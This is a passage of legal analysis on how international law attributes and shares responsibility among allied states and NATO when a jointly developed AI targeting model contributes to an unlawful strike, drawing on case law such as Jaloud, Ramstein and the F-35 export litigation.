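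Dropping the bomb is harder to attribute to NATO. Members that assign forces to an operation transfer operational command or control but keep full command. They can still discipline their troops, withdraw them or forbid a mission through a national caveat. If an officer from C could have refused the strike and did not, that is strong evidence that C controlled it. The best answer is probably that setting the threshold was NATO's act and the strike was C's, and that each is responsible if its own act was a breach. Whether NATO committed a breach is uncertain. It is not a party to the Geneva Conventions, so the claim would have to rest on customary law, and setting a threshold would have to count as part of planning an attack.

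The same act can also be attributed to both a state and an international organization. In *Nuhanović* (2013), the Dutch Supreme Court considered the conduct of Dutch peacekeepers who sent Muslim men out of their compound at Srebrenica in 1995, after which Bosnian Serb forces killed them. The court held the Netherlands responsible because its government had effective control over that conduct, even though the troops were under United Nations command. It found no rule against also attributing the act to the United Nations.

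### What the European Court of Human Rights has held

The European Court of Human Rights has moved from attributing acts in multinational operations to the international organisation towards attributing them to the state whose soldiers acted. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), it attributed detention by the NATO-led force in Kosovo to the United Nations because the Security Council kept "ultimate authority and control". NATO had operational command, but the court did not attribute the detention to NATO or to the states that supplied the commanders. Many lawyers criticised the test because the Security Council took no part in decisions to detain people.

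In *Al-Jedda* (2011), about a man whom British troops held in Iraq for more than three years, the court found that the detention was Britain's act because the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops. *Jaloud* (2014) is closer to the allied case. A Dutch officer fired at a car at a checkpoint in Iraq, and a passenger died. The Dutch contingent was under the operational control of a British officer, and the Netherlands argued that authority lay elsewhere. The court found that the troops were not at Britain's disposal, because the Dutch had kept full command and each contributing state could set its own rules on the use of force.

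By that reasoning, a state that keeps its own rules of engagement will find it hard to attribute a strike by its forces to the coalition, and even harder to attribute it to the partner that supplied the software.

The European Court of Human Rights applied similar logic to shared intelligence in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), which partly concerned material Britain received from foreign agencies. The court thought that the foreign agency had full control of the interception even where Britain had asked for it. Articles 6, 16 and 17 would matter only if the agency had been at Britain's disposal, or if Britain had assisted or directed the foreign state's wrongful act. For the bus case, this suggests that B's sensor feed stays B's conduct even if C asked B to point the sensor at that road, while C's use of the feed is C's conduct.

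None of these judgments decides whose act a strike is when one ally chooses the target and another drops the bomb. The court came close to that question in *Hanan* (2021). In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, ordered two American aircraft to bomb a pair of stolen fuel tankers, and the strike killed the applicant's two young sons. The applicant complained only about Germany's investigation, which the court found adequate, so it never had to rule on whose act the bombing was. It had avoided the same issue in *Banković* (2001), on NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station, by holding that the victims were outside the member states' jurisdiction. The court also has no authority over the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

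### Does AI open a gap?

Nothing in the analysis so far depends on the tool being AI, and Pacholska argues, contrary to some writers, that nothing should. In Pacholska's hypothetical case, villagers carrying machetes flee an armed group at night and run towards a military base, whose automated defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm hostile intent, and the commander approves fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires by itself.

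On her account, responsibility is easy to assign in the autonomous version, because not everything feasible was done to verify the target and the wrongful conduct is the commander's decision to use such a weapon. The version with sentries may leave nobody responsible, because the commander may have made an honest and reasonable mistake. Any gap therefore comes from the law on mistakes and would also exist if a tired sentry had made the error without a computer.

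That is convincing on attribution but less convincing as reassurance, at least for a tool with several makers. Pacholska thinks it makes no legal difference whether the false information came from AI or from human sentries, because what counts is whether the commander verified the target. But C's commander can be reasonable precisely because A did not share its test results. Splitting the work among states causes that problem, and AI makes it more likely because a model's faults are hard to see from outside.

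Boutin also rejects the idea of a gap in state responsibility, but for a different reason. She argues that attribution requires human conduct with a causal link to the breach, so she looks beyond the operator to the decision to deploy the system or the setting of its operating limits.

Boutin's premise about causation is open to doubt. Pacholska maintains that state responsibility, unlike many domestic liability rules, does not depend on causation, and Article 4 does not require it. An officer who taps "approve" without thinking has still acted, and one who fails to check has committed an omission, which also counts as conduct. The strike is therefore attributable to State C without relying on earlier decisions. Boutin's argument is more useful on breach, because it gives investigators those earlier decisions to examine. If State C bought the model without testing it, for example, that may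 be a separate breach committed before the mission.

In a co-developed system, A makes some of those earlier decisions. Boutin includes developers among the people whose conduct increasingly matters. But the strike does not become A's act merely because A's developers influenced it more than C's commander did. The developers acted for A when they built the model, and a claimant would need to show that A breached a duty in building it.

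Those who see a responsibility gap often mean a gap in individual accountability. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic warned in 2015 that it would be difficult to hold individuals to account for fully autonomous weapons, but thought it relatively easy to assign responsibility to the state that used them. Pacholska reports that a few scholars claim the acts of a fully autonomous machine are a state's acts only if the state has direct and effective control over it. That seems to take a test designed for rebels and apply it to equipment. A state's missile launch counts as its act whether or not the state effectively controls the missile after launch.

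Zigane points out that when an armed group uses AI supplied by a state, opaque software and weakened human control make it very hard to prove that the state directed a particular violation. This matters to allies that pass a shared tool on to a militia, but much less while their own forces use it, because Article 4 requires no proof of control.

Pacholska suggests only one change. If armies ever field weapons that rewrite their own rules of operation, she would treat the weapon as an agent of the fielding state, in the same way as an organ. She wants to be fair to a commander who used a reviewed and tested weapon in the conditions it was tested for. Boutin worries that a similar construction implies machines have some kind of legal or moral agency, though Pacholska says she does not mean this. A more basic objection for allies is that the proposal needs a rule for deciding which of them is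 the "fielding state" if one owns the vessel, a second controls it and a third wrote the classifier.

### The Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility

A group of academics led by André Nollkaemper, and including Boutin, wrote the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020) to try to fill the gap left by Article 47. The principles are a non-binding proposal to judges and governments, based on the Commission's 2001 and 2011 rules. They apply to both states and organisations, so one set of principles would cover A, B, C and NATO.

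Under the Principles, states and organisations share responsibility when they commit one or more wrongful acts that contribute to an indivisible injury, meaning harm that nobody can sensibly divide among those who caused it. This covers both the Corfu Channel pattern and the joint attack. The deaths on the bus are indivisible because no one can assign some of them to A's silence about the flaw and the rest to C's hurried approval. If both the silence and the approval were wrongful, A and C would share responsibility even though they did different things at different times. Each would in principle owe full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible. The Commission left that exception open.

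Under the Principles, a participant would still share responsibility only if it had committed a wrongful act of its own. B's labelled images may have made the model worse at recognising buses, but no general rule prohibits supplying mediocre training data, so B would not share responsibility on that ground alone. State A would not share responsibility either if it had no duty to disclose the flaw and did not knowingly assist an unlawful strike.

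## Complicity: helping a partner's unlawful strike

Even if State A had no duty to tell State C about the flaw in its model, it may still have acted wrongfully by supplying the model. Under Article 16 of the 2001 Articles, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of that act and if the act would also have been wrongful for the aiding state. The aiding state is responsible for its help, which does not relieve the other state of responsibility for the strike.

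The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007, when it ruled on Serbia's part in the Srebrenica genocide. Lawyers still have little practice to go on. Nolte and Aust wrote in 2009 that the rules on complicity were "not sufficiently developed" to give clear answers in every case then in dispute. Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2018) report in *Workshop on Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* that one participant in a meeting of government practitioners and scholars argued that no state had ever been held responsible for complicity.

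### What counts as help

*Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan 2016) defines aid broadly, including weapons, money, technical support, intelligence and the use of territory, but excluding mere approval or encouragement. On the traditional view, which some scholars dispute, an omission is not aid either, so A's silence about the buses does not count. A's delivery of the model is aid, as are B's images and sensor feed.

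The help must also contribute significantly to the wrongful act, though it need not be essential. The International Law Commission's commentary makes this threshold less clear by referring elsewhere to help that contributed "only to a minor degree". Moynihan gives an example near each end of the range. A state that lets a partner's bombers refuel on their way to an unlawful attack has contributed significantly, because the target would otherwise be much harder to reach. A state that gives a partner ten jeeps for traffic police, freeing the partner's other jeeps for use in abuses elsewhere, probably has not.

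A model that draws a box around a bus is closer to the refuelling base than to the jeeps. Without the model, C's commander would probably never have looked at that bus on a road with 2,000 vehicles. The live feed is also closer to the refuelling base, since the commander saw the bus through it. B's training images are harder to classify. If they made up one percent of the set, the only way to tell whether they caused this error would be to retrain the model without them. Software that only speeds up a headquarters' paperwork, and so frees analysts for targeting, resembles the jeeps.

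Code that A wrote years before the strike can still be assistance. Article 16 sets no time limit, and help normally comes before the act it helps. *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (Milanovic 2021) compares the helper to someone who sells a gun, which the buyer may not fire until long afterwards. The passage of time still matters, because little of A's work may be left in the model after three years of C's own retraining, and because A may have known nothing, when it wrote the code, about the war in which C would use it.

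But software suppliers, unlike gun sellers, usually stay involved after the sale, fixing bugs, renewing licences and adjusting thresholds. Each of these is a new act of assistance, which a court could judge by what A knew at the time, and in a co-developed system such acts are almost continuous.

### A rule that binds both states

Article 16 applies only if the act would have been wrongful for the helper too. Moynihan traces this to the principle that a treaty creates no duties for states that have not joined it. For example, Britain has joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States has not. If British forces laid such mines with the help of American planning software, the United States would not be complicit under Article 16, because the ban does not bind it. If American forces laid them with British software, Britain would not be complicit under Article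 16 either, because the Americans would not have breached the ban. Britain would still have broken the convention, which separately forbids its members to assist anyone in laying mines.

Milanovic explains that it is enough for the two states' duties to have the same content, even if they do not come from the same treaty. Customary law forbids every state from directing attacks at civilians and requires it to verify its targets, so the bus case usually meets this test even if A never ratified Additional Protocol I.

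The difficulty arises where the Protocol goes further than custom, or where a state believes that it does. When an attacker doubts whether a normally civilian object is in military use, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Suppose C has ratified the Protocol, but A has not and denies that custom contains this presumption. C's commander recognises a bus, cannot tell after every feasible check whether it is carrying soldiers, and fires on it. C has probably breached the Protocol, but whether A can be complicit depends on whether custom contains the presumption.

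### Knowledge, intent and not asking

The main dispute is about the helper's state of mind. The text of Article 16 requires "knowledge of the circumstances". In its commentary, the Commission wrote that the state must also give its help "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, and that the officials responsible must have "intended" that result. A government that sells bombs to a state it knows will drop them on markets, and cares only about the money, is complicit under the text but not under a strict reading of the commentary.

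Those who favour a knowledge test point out that the Commission's members scrutinise the text of its articles more closely than the commentary. They add that an individual who knowingly helps with a war crime is already guilty under customary criminal law, so it would be odd if an official went to prison while the state that employed him had done nothing wrong. Their opponents reply that governments would never have accepted so wide a rule, because states routinely help partners with imperfect records, for example against terrorism, and a knowledge test might end much of that help. Most governments have not taken a public position, and the International Court of Justice did not settle the point in 2007. It held that a helper must "at the least" have acted knowingly, and found no proof that Serbia's authorities were clearly aware of the genocide that Bosnian Serb forces were committing or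 about to commit.

Milanovic thinks this is a false choice, because many legal systems treat a result as intended if a person foresees it as practically certain and goes ahead. He quotes an English example of a man who blows up an aircraft in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo. The man may not want the crew to die, but in law he intends to kill them.

Applying this to states, Milanovic would find a helper complicit if it wanted to facilitate the wrongful act, even if it doubted it would succeed. Without that wish, it would be complicit only if it helped while practically certain that the partner would commit the act and that its help would be used. He adds one exception for wilful blindness, where officials deliberately avoid information that would have made them certain. He presents this as the best reading of the rule and does not claim that state practice proves it.

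He also concedes that nobody can say exactly where near-certainty begins. If being 95 percent sure counts as knowledge, he asks, what about 90 or 75? (These figures measure confidence that a partner will break the law. They have nothing to do with the 95 correct flags in every 100 that A's model achieved in tests.)

Carelessness is not enough on this view. The Netherlands proposed that a state should be responsible if it "should have known", but the Commission did not take up the proposal. The Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility nevertheless include that standard, partly because of the Corfu Channel case. Milanovic answers that the court inferred from Albania's close watch over its waters that Albania did know of the mines. His reading is persuasive. He also reasonably objects that a duty to investigate every partner for possible breaches of every rule, down to trade law, would be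 a heavy burden.

Moynihan reports that most commentators require the helper to know that the partner's act will be illegal, whereas Milanovic requires it to know only the facts that make the act illegal. If A's lawyers sincerely believe that a two-second look at a screen is adequate verification, Milanovic would not accept that belief as an excuse.

Complicity also depends on whose knowledge counts as the state's. An official's rank is irrelevant, but Milanovic looks mainly to the people who decide on the help or provide it, and admits that it is hard to judge a state whose departments do not share information. State A's testers may know that the model confuses buses with trucks, while its liaison officers know that C's crews approve strikes in two seconds. If neither group tells the other, A's officials collectively know both facts, but none of them has connected the two.

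### What an error rate tells the supplier

A probably cannot avoid responsibility by saying that it never knew which flag would be wrong. If 5 flags in every 100 are wrong and C strikes every flagged vehicle without checking, the chance that 100 strikes will include at least one civilian vehicle is above 99 percent (1 − 0.95^100). Milanovic points out that even in criminal law an accomplice need not foresee the time, place or number of the crimes.

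But a strike on a falsely flagged vehicle may be a reasonable mistake, and on the reading Pacholska defends, a reasonable mistake does not breach the rule of distinction. Suppose C's analysts check carefully and catch nine wrong flags in ten. Of 1,000 flagged vehicles, 50 will be civilian, and about five of those will be struck. It is uncomfortable that State A can predict the number of these strikes quite accurately and still not know of any breach.

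State A therefore needs to know how C uses the boxes before it can be complicit. If A's liaison officers watch C's crews approve box after box in two seconds each, without looking at the available video, A can be practically certain that C is failing to verify its targets. The duty is to make an effort to verify, so a crew can breach it even when the vehicle turns out to be an army truck.

The figure of 5 in 100 is also far too low for the road with 1,900 civilian vehicles, where half the flags are false. If B tells A about the traffic but A does not tell C, C's commander may make a reasonable mistake, in which case there is no wrongful act for A to be complicit in. Article 16 therefore gives A no reason to warn C, and A can even avoid responsibility by keeping quiet.

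### When reports arrive and support continues

State A delivers the model in January, knowing its test results but nothing about how C's crews work. State B has supplied its images. At this point, neither is complicit in anything C may do. In March, C hits the bus while B's feed is running. A and B are not complicit in that strike unless they already knew how C's crews worked. The strike also does not make them certain about the next one, since the first may have been a reasonable mistake and C may have corrected its procedures.

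By June, investigators have documented five more strikes on civilian vehicles. C's logs, which A can read, show approvals within seconds, and C has changed nothing. If A sends out an update in July and B keeps its feed pointed at the road, both can foresee that their help will contribute to more unverified strikes. On Milanovic's test they would be responsible for helping with the later strikes, though not for the bus. B is more exposed because it provides new help every hour. If C runs its own copy of the model and A does nothing further, A may avoid responsibility, because complicity traditionally excludes omissions.

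Something similar happened with detainees after 2001. Milanovic cites the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which counted 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew of or suspected mistreatment, or should have suspected it in the committee's view. Individual officials may not have understood at first, but Milanovic considers that excuse "impossible to sustain" once a pattern had emerged. The committee thought the agencies might have turned a blind eye but found no "smoking gun" showing a deliberate policy, which suggests that wilful blindness would be hard to prove in court. One participant at the 2018 workshop said that allies stop sharing intelligence once they actually know of wrongdoing, but the 232 cases cast doubt on that.

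According to Letts, in *Intelligence sharing among coalition forces*, an official inquiry into a 2010 raid in Afghanistan found that New Zealand troops could reasonably rely on the intelligence behind it. The inquiry also found that New Zealand's agencies did not respond as they should have when they learned that Afghan authorities might have tortured a detainee.

State A might say that it built a general-purpose detector to help C win the war and never meant to help with any particular strike. Milanovic rejects this defence when a pattern of violations is evident and the help materially contributed to them.

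### British bases and the war with Iran

The American and Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Britain had refused to let the United States use British bases for the attack, reportedly because the Attorney General had advised that this could make Britain complicit. On 1 March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, allowed the United States to use them for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", destroying Iranian missiles at source. The bases included RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

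In a published summary of its legal position, the government limited the permission to missile facilities "involved in launching strikes at regional allies". It relied on Britain's own right of self-defence and on that of Gulf states that had asked for help. Later in March it extended the permission to missile sites that threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz. *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that* (Orakhelashvili, 2026) examines this change.

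Several elements of Article 16 are easy to establish here. A base for bombers is almost exactly Moynihan's example of significant help, and the Commission cited Britain's decision to let American aircraft fly from British bases to attack Libya in 1986. Britain would struggle to claim that it did not know the circumstances, because it first refused on legal advice. So its case depends on showing that the strikes it helps are lawful.

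Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) comes closest to a defence. The article treats the original American and Israeli attack as unlawful, because Iran had not attacked and was not about to, so Iran could hit back at American bases. But Iran also struck airports, hotels and a port in Gulf states. Those strikes served no defensive purpose, so the Gulf states were entitled to defend themselves and seek help. An American aircraft that destroys a launcher aimed at Dubai is therefore acting lawfully, and a state that helps it is not complicit. Just Security calls the basic logic "legally compelling".

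It also casts doubt on whether Britain can keep to the limits, because the same bases, command structures and intelligence serve both the defence of the Gulf and the wider campaign, and a missile depot may be a target in both. The justification would lapse if Iran stopped firing at the Gulf. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) adds that nobody may be able to tell which facility fired at whom. On a strict reading of the limits, American pilots could not attack missiles aimed at their own forces.

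*When Restraint Becomes Complicity*, a 20 April 2026 article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, goes further. It argues that no strike can be separated from the others as defensive, because all of them form part of one war of aggression and use the same infrastructure. This seems too sweeping, because it would bar the Gulf states from accepting American help against missiles that were hitting their airports. Still, Orakhelashvili also questions whether those states could lawfully ask for that help from a state engaged in aggression against Iran.

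The United Nations definition of aggression covers a state that lets another state use its territory for an attack. Orakhelashvili regards Diego Garcia as Mauritian territory, so he does not think Britain commits aggression merely by opening the base there. He would still hold Britain responsible, as one of several responsible states, for damage done by aircraft that flew from the base to take part in an unlawful attack.

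A lawful defensive campaign can still include an unlawful strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) raised this issue in a letter to the Attorney General, asking whether Britain helps to select or verify targets, whether it monitors the results of strikes, and what American conduct would lead it to end the permission. The Foreign Secretary had responded to similar questions on 2 March by referring to "longstanding operational arrangements". Human Rights Watch also cited the destruction of the school in Minab, which as far as it knew involved no British base, and asked what part AI played in determining targets.

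Suppose a bomber from Fairford is sent to strike a "missile facility" that Maven proposed from an old database entry, and the building is now a school. Britain's limits on target types would not have stopped the flight, because the building was recorded as a missile facility. The Minab strike alone would probably not make Britain practically certain of a second such strike, but several more traced to the same outdated records, while bombers kept taking off, might. It would be wilful blindness if ministers had decided not to look at strike results so that they would not know, but negligence if nobody had thought to set up a system for looking, and on Milanovic's reading negligence falls outside Article 16.

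A court might not decide any of this. In 2003 the Irish High Court heard a claim, citing Article 16, over Ireland's help to aircraft engaged in the attack on Iraq, and held that the matter was not one for judges. But according to Moynihan, Germany's Federal Administrative Court held in 2005 that the attack was unlawful and that German aid to it would also be wrongful. Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, is a closer parallel to hosting a partner's software. According to Völkerrechtsblog, German courts found no breach of international law in the relay of drone-control data through the base for strikes in Yemen, but a relay for strikes on Iran would probably be different.

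### How a co-developer can limit its exposure

Moynihan advises states to make enquiries before they help. For lethal strikes, these include asking who is responsible at each level of the partner's chain of command, how the partner selects targets, and how it assesses the damage afterwards. A co-developer can ask more specific questions, such as how long C's analysts look at each box and how much civilian traffic the road carries.

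State A can then attach conditions. In 2016 Italy reportedly agreed to let armed American drones fly from Sicily case by case, and only to protect personnel on the ground. A software agreement could set a minimum confidence threshold, require a second source of intelligence before any strike, and oblige C to return its logs. The program can enforce the threshold, but it cannot ensure that an officer reviews the video carefully.

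Assurances are weaker. In cases about the risk of ill-treatment, the European Court of Human Rights does not accept them as sufficient on their own and examines whether they would work in practice, though it criticised Macedonia in *El-Masri* for not seeking one. C's written promise to respect the law of war would be worth little to A once the logs recorded two-second approvals.

Monitoring can also increase a state's legal exposure, because logs that reveal C's habits give A the knowledge that Article 16 requires. Collecting them protects A only if A is prepared to act on them. A cautious ministry may therefore be tempted not to collect them, but if it refuses for that reason, it risks a finding of wilful blindness, and its engineers lose the information they need to fix the model.

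A state's last resort is to withdraw its help. Britain reportedly paused some intelligence-sharing on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean in late 2025, and it could refuse to let more bombers use its runways. A co-developer may find it harder to stop. Milanovic observes that a partner cannot unlearn intelligence, and code that every partner has copied is largely impossible to take back too. State A would have to arrange its exit at the start, with licences that expire or an agreed right to withhold updates. C has good reason to object, since it would be relying in combat on a tool that another government could switch off.

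Placing conditions on assistance can also add to a state's legal duties. Human Rights Watch took Britain's limits on the use of its bases as proof that Britain could influence American conduct, and argued that this influence strengthened Britain's duty under Common Article 1 to ensure respect for the law of war.

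## The duty to ensure respect for the law of war, and what courts have required

Human Rights Watch's argument about the British bases rests on Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, in which states "undertake to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". It is agreed that a state must obey the Conventions and make its own forces obey them, but there is dispute over whether it must also try to make its allies obey.

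On the broad reading, Common Article 1 covers conduct that Article 16, the rule on complicity, leaves out. By June, in the example, C's crews were approving strikes within seconds, and State A could see this in their logs. A might have escaped Article 16 by sending no more updates and saying nothing, but its silence could breach Common Article 1. A foreseeable risk triggers the duty, so nobody would have to show that A wanted the strikes or was practically certain of the next one. The duty is one of conduct, so a court would judge A's efforts, not their result. If A warned C's commanders and used what leverage it had, A complied even if the crews carried on as before.

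According to Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which publishes the best-known commentary on the Conventions, divides the duty in two. States must not encourage or assist violations. They must also use their influence to prevent or end violations, but this second duty requires only due diligence, the effort that can be expected of a state with their knowledge and influence. At the 2018 workshop, some participants who wanted proof of intent for complicity accepted a lower threshold for Common Article 1's ban on assistance. Another participant worried about coalitions in which one member occasionally "misbehaves" while its partners urge it to stop, and thought that only something like an intent test would let those partners keep working with it.

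The bus adds a complication because the 1949 Conventions mostly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, while the targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I. The Protocol's first article repeats the undertaking to ensure respect, but the Protocol binds Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and not the United States. For a partner outside the Protocol, a duty to restrain an ally's targeting would have to come from customary law. The Red Cross says that this customary duty exists, and that states must exert their influence "to the degree possible" to stop violations. Governments that reject the broad reading of the treaty are unlikely to accept it as custom.

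### Allies, or only a state's own people?

The High Court set out both readings in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (2025), in which a Palestinian human rights organisation challenged British arms exports. Al-Haq argued that the ordinary meaning of "ensure respect" covers any state whose conduct Britain can influence. The British government argued that the words cover only people within a state's own jurisdiction. It said that a duty to police other states would be so heavy and novel that the drafters would have spelled it out, and asked how far such a duty would go if the other state refused to comply.

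The text alone does not settle whether states must ensure that other states respect the law. "Ensure" must add something to "respect", but that could be a duty to control private citizens and militias at home. The drafting history supports this narrow reading. When the Dutch jurist Frits Kalshoven studied the records in the 1990s, he found that delegates wanted a country's whole population to obey the rules, particularly in civil wars, and he found little sign that they meant states to supervise each other. The Red Cross had, however, told the 1949 conference that states should do all in their power to have the Conventions' principles applied universally, and it wrote in its 1952 commentary that other parties, "neutral, allied or enemy", should try to bring a violator back into compliance. Lawyers also treat drafting records as secondary, using them mainly to confirm a meaning or to resolve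 an unclear text.

The 1986 Nicaragua judgment supports both broad and narrow readings of the duty to ensure respect. The International Court of Justice held that the duty came from general principles of humanitarian law as well as from the Geneva Conventions, and that the United States therefore must not encourage the contra rebels to violate the Conventions. It found that the United States had done so by distributing a manual on psychological operations. The court thus applied the duty beyond a state's own forces, but only to forbid encouragement, and did not say that the United States had to restrain anyone.

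The International Court of Justice went further in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, which says that every state party must ensure compliance whether or not it is involved in the conflict. Judge Kooijmans objected that the court gave no grounds for this. The court repeated the statement in a 2024 order in Nicaragua's case against Germany over arms for Israel, although it declined to order Germany to stop. The British government responds that nobody seriously argued the point in any of these cases.

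Britain concedes that its view may be a minority one, but says that in later practice states have only expressed opinions about the duty and have never acted on it to make another state comply. That is hard to check because governments usually press their allies in private. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser rejected the "expansive interpretation" of the duty but said that the United States encourages its partners to obey the law as a matter of policy, so American pressure on an ally does not show that the United States considers itself legally bound to apply that pressure.

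An international court would probably adopt the broad reading, given what the International Court of Justice has already said. But the United States, Britain and Canada reject it. They include two of the three AUKUS governments and three of the Five Eyes, and their lawyers are unlikely to write the broader duty into a project agreement.

### What the broad reading would ask of State A

The 2016 Red Cross commentary, which Human Rights Watch quotes, describes the duty as "particularly strong in the case of a partner in a joint operation". A government that finances, equips or trains another state's forces is in a unique position to influence them, and one that supplies the model that finds their targets surely is too. How much A must do would depend on how foreseeable the violations are, how grave they would be, and what means A has.

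Participants at the 2018 workshop discussed whether a state must identify the risk, reduce it, and then decide whether it is reasonable to proceed. This would require A to make the enquiries and set the conditions that a prudent state would use anyway to avoid complicity, and also to ask whether C investigates its own errors. On the broad reading, A could be in breach merely for failing to take these steps.

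Participants disagreed about what happens if some risk remains after a state takes reasonable precautions. Some thought the state is not liable if the violation occurs anyway, while others thought that going ahead despite a real remaining risk is itself a breach. They also asked whether a state breaches the duty if the feared violation never happens. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns of a serious risk, but that a state breaches it only if genocide takes place. If Common Article 1 works the same way, A could ignore the logs all summer and not be in breach until C carried out an unlawful strike.

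Suspending updates may be the wrong last step. Suppose the July update teaches the model to tell buses from covered trucks. If A withholds it, C's crews will go on approving boxes in two seconds with a worse model. A would do better to send the correction and withhold something C wants, such as new categories of target, or to end C's licence if that is possible.

The broad reading leaves the same gap as Article 16. If C's commander makes a reasonable mistake because A concealed the traffic figures, there may be no violation for A to prevent.

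### Ramstein

The litigation over the Ramstein air base is the closest any court has come to the case of a state hosting part of a partner's weapon system. American forces told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that they would build a satellite relay station there and use it, among other things, to control armed drones abroad. The ministry had no objection. According to *No responsibility, no consequences* by ECCHR, the Berlin legal group that supported the claimants, the United States could not steer its drones over Yemen in real time without the data that passes through the base.

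In August 2012 a drone strike killed relatives of the Yemeni claimants, who sued the German government in 2014. They lost in Cologne but won in part on appeal in Münster in 2019. According to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), the Münster court found indications that past US drone strikes had broken international law. It ordered the government to ensure that any US use of Ramstein for strikes in Yemen was lawful, and to press the United States if necessary. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ruling in 2020 because it considered Germany's diplomatic steps sufficient.

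The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the claimants' complaint on 15 July 2025, but it recognised that Germany can owe a duty to foreigners abroad whom an ally endangers. It drew this duty from the right to life in the German constitution, not from Common Article 1. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner 2026) explains the reasoning. Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core of the law of war, but individuals cannot sue on it. The mandate becomes an enforceable duty if Germany has made a specific contribution of some weight and there is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the relevant rules. Past violations are evidence of that danger but do not prove it. Judges must give great weight to the German government's view of the law if that view is defensible.

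On Frau and Brunner's reading, the relay station's central role was enough of a contribution because the infrastructure had been deliberately built in Germany for the drones. The claim failed because it did not establish a danger of systematic violations. The court found that the American interpretation of who may be attacked and how much harm to bystanders is lawful was defensible, and that American practice stayed within it. It also referred to the trust that normally exists between allies. Frau and Brunner find this somewhat reasonable, since joint NATO exercises show German officials how American forces make decisions.

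If B were Germany and hosted the server that runs A's model, it would probably meet the condition of a weighty contribution. The danger of systematic violations would be much harder to prove. The model's known error rate would not be enough, but logs showing months of two-second approvals might be. B might be able to read those logs because it hosts the server.

In February 2026, the same court declined to hear a man from Gaza who challenged licences for German tank gearboxes. Israeli attacks had killed his wife and infant daughter. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), by two ECCHR lawyers, the judges considered that Germany's export control system already satisfied the general mandate and that he had no standing to challenge a licence. They also counted diplomatic talks and Israeli assurances as safeguards. The lawyers, whose organisation supported the complaint,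 reasonably object that the court treated the existence of rules as proof that the rules protect anyone. Frau and Brunner, who have no such stake, were surprised that the court invoked Germany's reliability as an ally, because Israel is not a treaty ally.

### F-35 parts in Britain

The F-35 fighter is the best precedent for a co-developed weapon, because eight partner nations produce and maintain it together. Britain contributes more components than any partner except the United States, and is the only supplier of many critical ones. Israel, a customer rather than a partner, buys finished aircraft and draws spares from a Global Spares Pool that manufacturers in all the partner nations supply.

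In September 2024 the British government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war in Gaza. It suspended licences for equipment that might be used there, but it blocked F-35 parts only if it could identify them as destined for Israel. Officials generally could not tell who would receive a part once it entered the F-35 programme's shared pool.

On 30 June 2025 the High Court refused Al-Haq permission to challenge the exemption. English judges do not normally interpret a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, and nothing in the export rules gave them a reason to do so here. They held that the real decision was whether Britain would stay in the programme, which was a matter for ministers. The minister had also openly departed from his usual licensing criteria, so he could not have misapplied them. The judges added that, even if they were wrong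 on these points, they would ask only whether the government's view of international law was tenable, and they found that it was. They were willing to assume that a duty to ensure respect exists in customary law, but found that states disagreed too much about its content for it to become part of English law.

The judgment therefore leaves open which reading of Common Article 1 is correct, and is more informative on how a joint programme constrains its members. The Defence Secretary advised that, under the memorandum the partners signed at the start, Britain could not stop licensing parts for Israel without affecting the whole programme. The judges accepted that there was no realistic prospect of persuading the other partners to cut Israel off. They heard the reasons in closed session, so outsiders cannot test them. They also observed that if Britain owes the duty, so does every other partner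 that has joined the Conventions.

On 12 November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2025). According to *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* (2025), by the campaigning legal organisation GLAN, no further challenge is possible in the British courts, and the Court of Appeal made no finding that the exemption was compatible with the law of war. Both courts had decided only that this question was not for them to answer.

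### F-35 parts in the Netherlands

The Netherlands was in a different position because the destination of the F-35 parts it shipped could be checked. It hosts one of three international hubs that store American-supplied parts for delivery to users, as NJB's *Dutch storage and supply of F-35 fighter jet parts* explains. On 12 February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s to commit serious violations of the law of war in Gaza, and ordered the state to stop all exports and transit of F-35 parts to Israel. The government carried out the order by changing two general licences, which authorise a whole class of shipments in advance.

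The government appealed, arguing that a ban was effectively meaningless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway, according to WorldECR (2025). The International Court of Justice had called a similar argument irrelevant in the 2007 genocide case. It held that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. That ruling concerned genocide, but the reasoning suits any duty of conduct. It suits a co-developed system especially well, since every partner could otherwise argue that the others would have gone ahead anyway.

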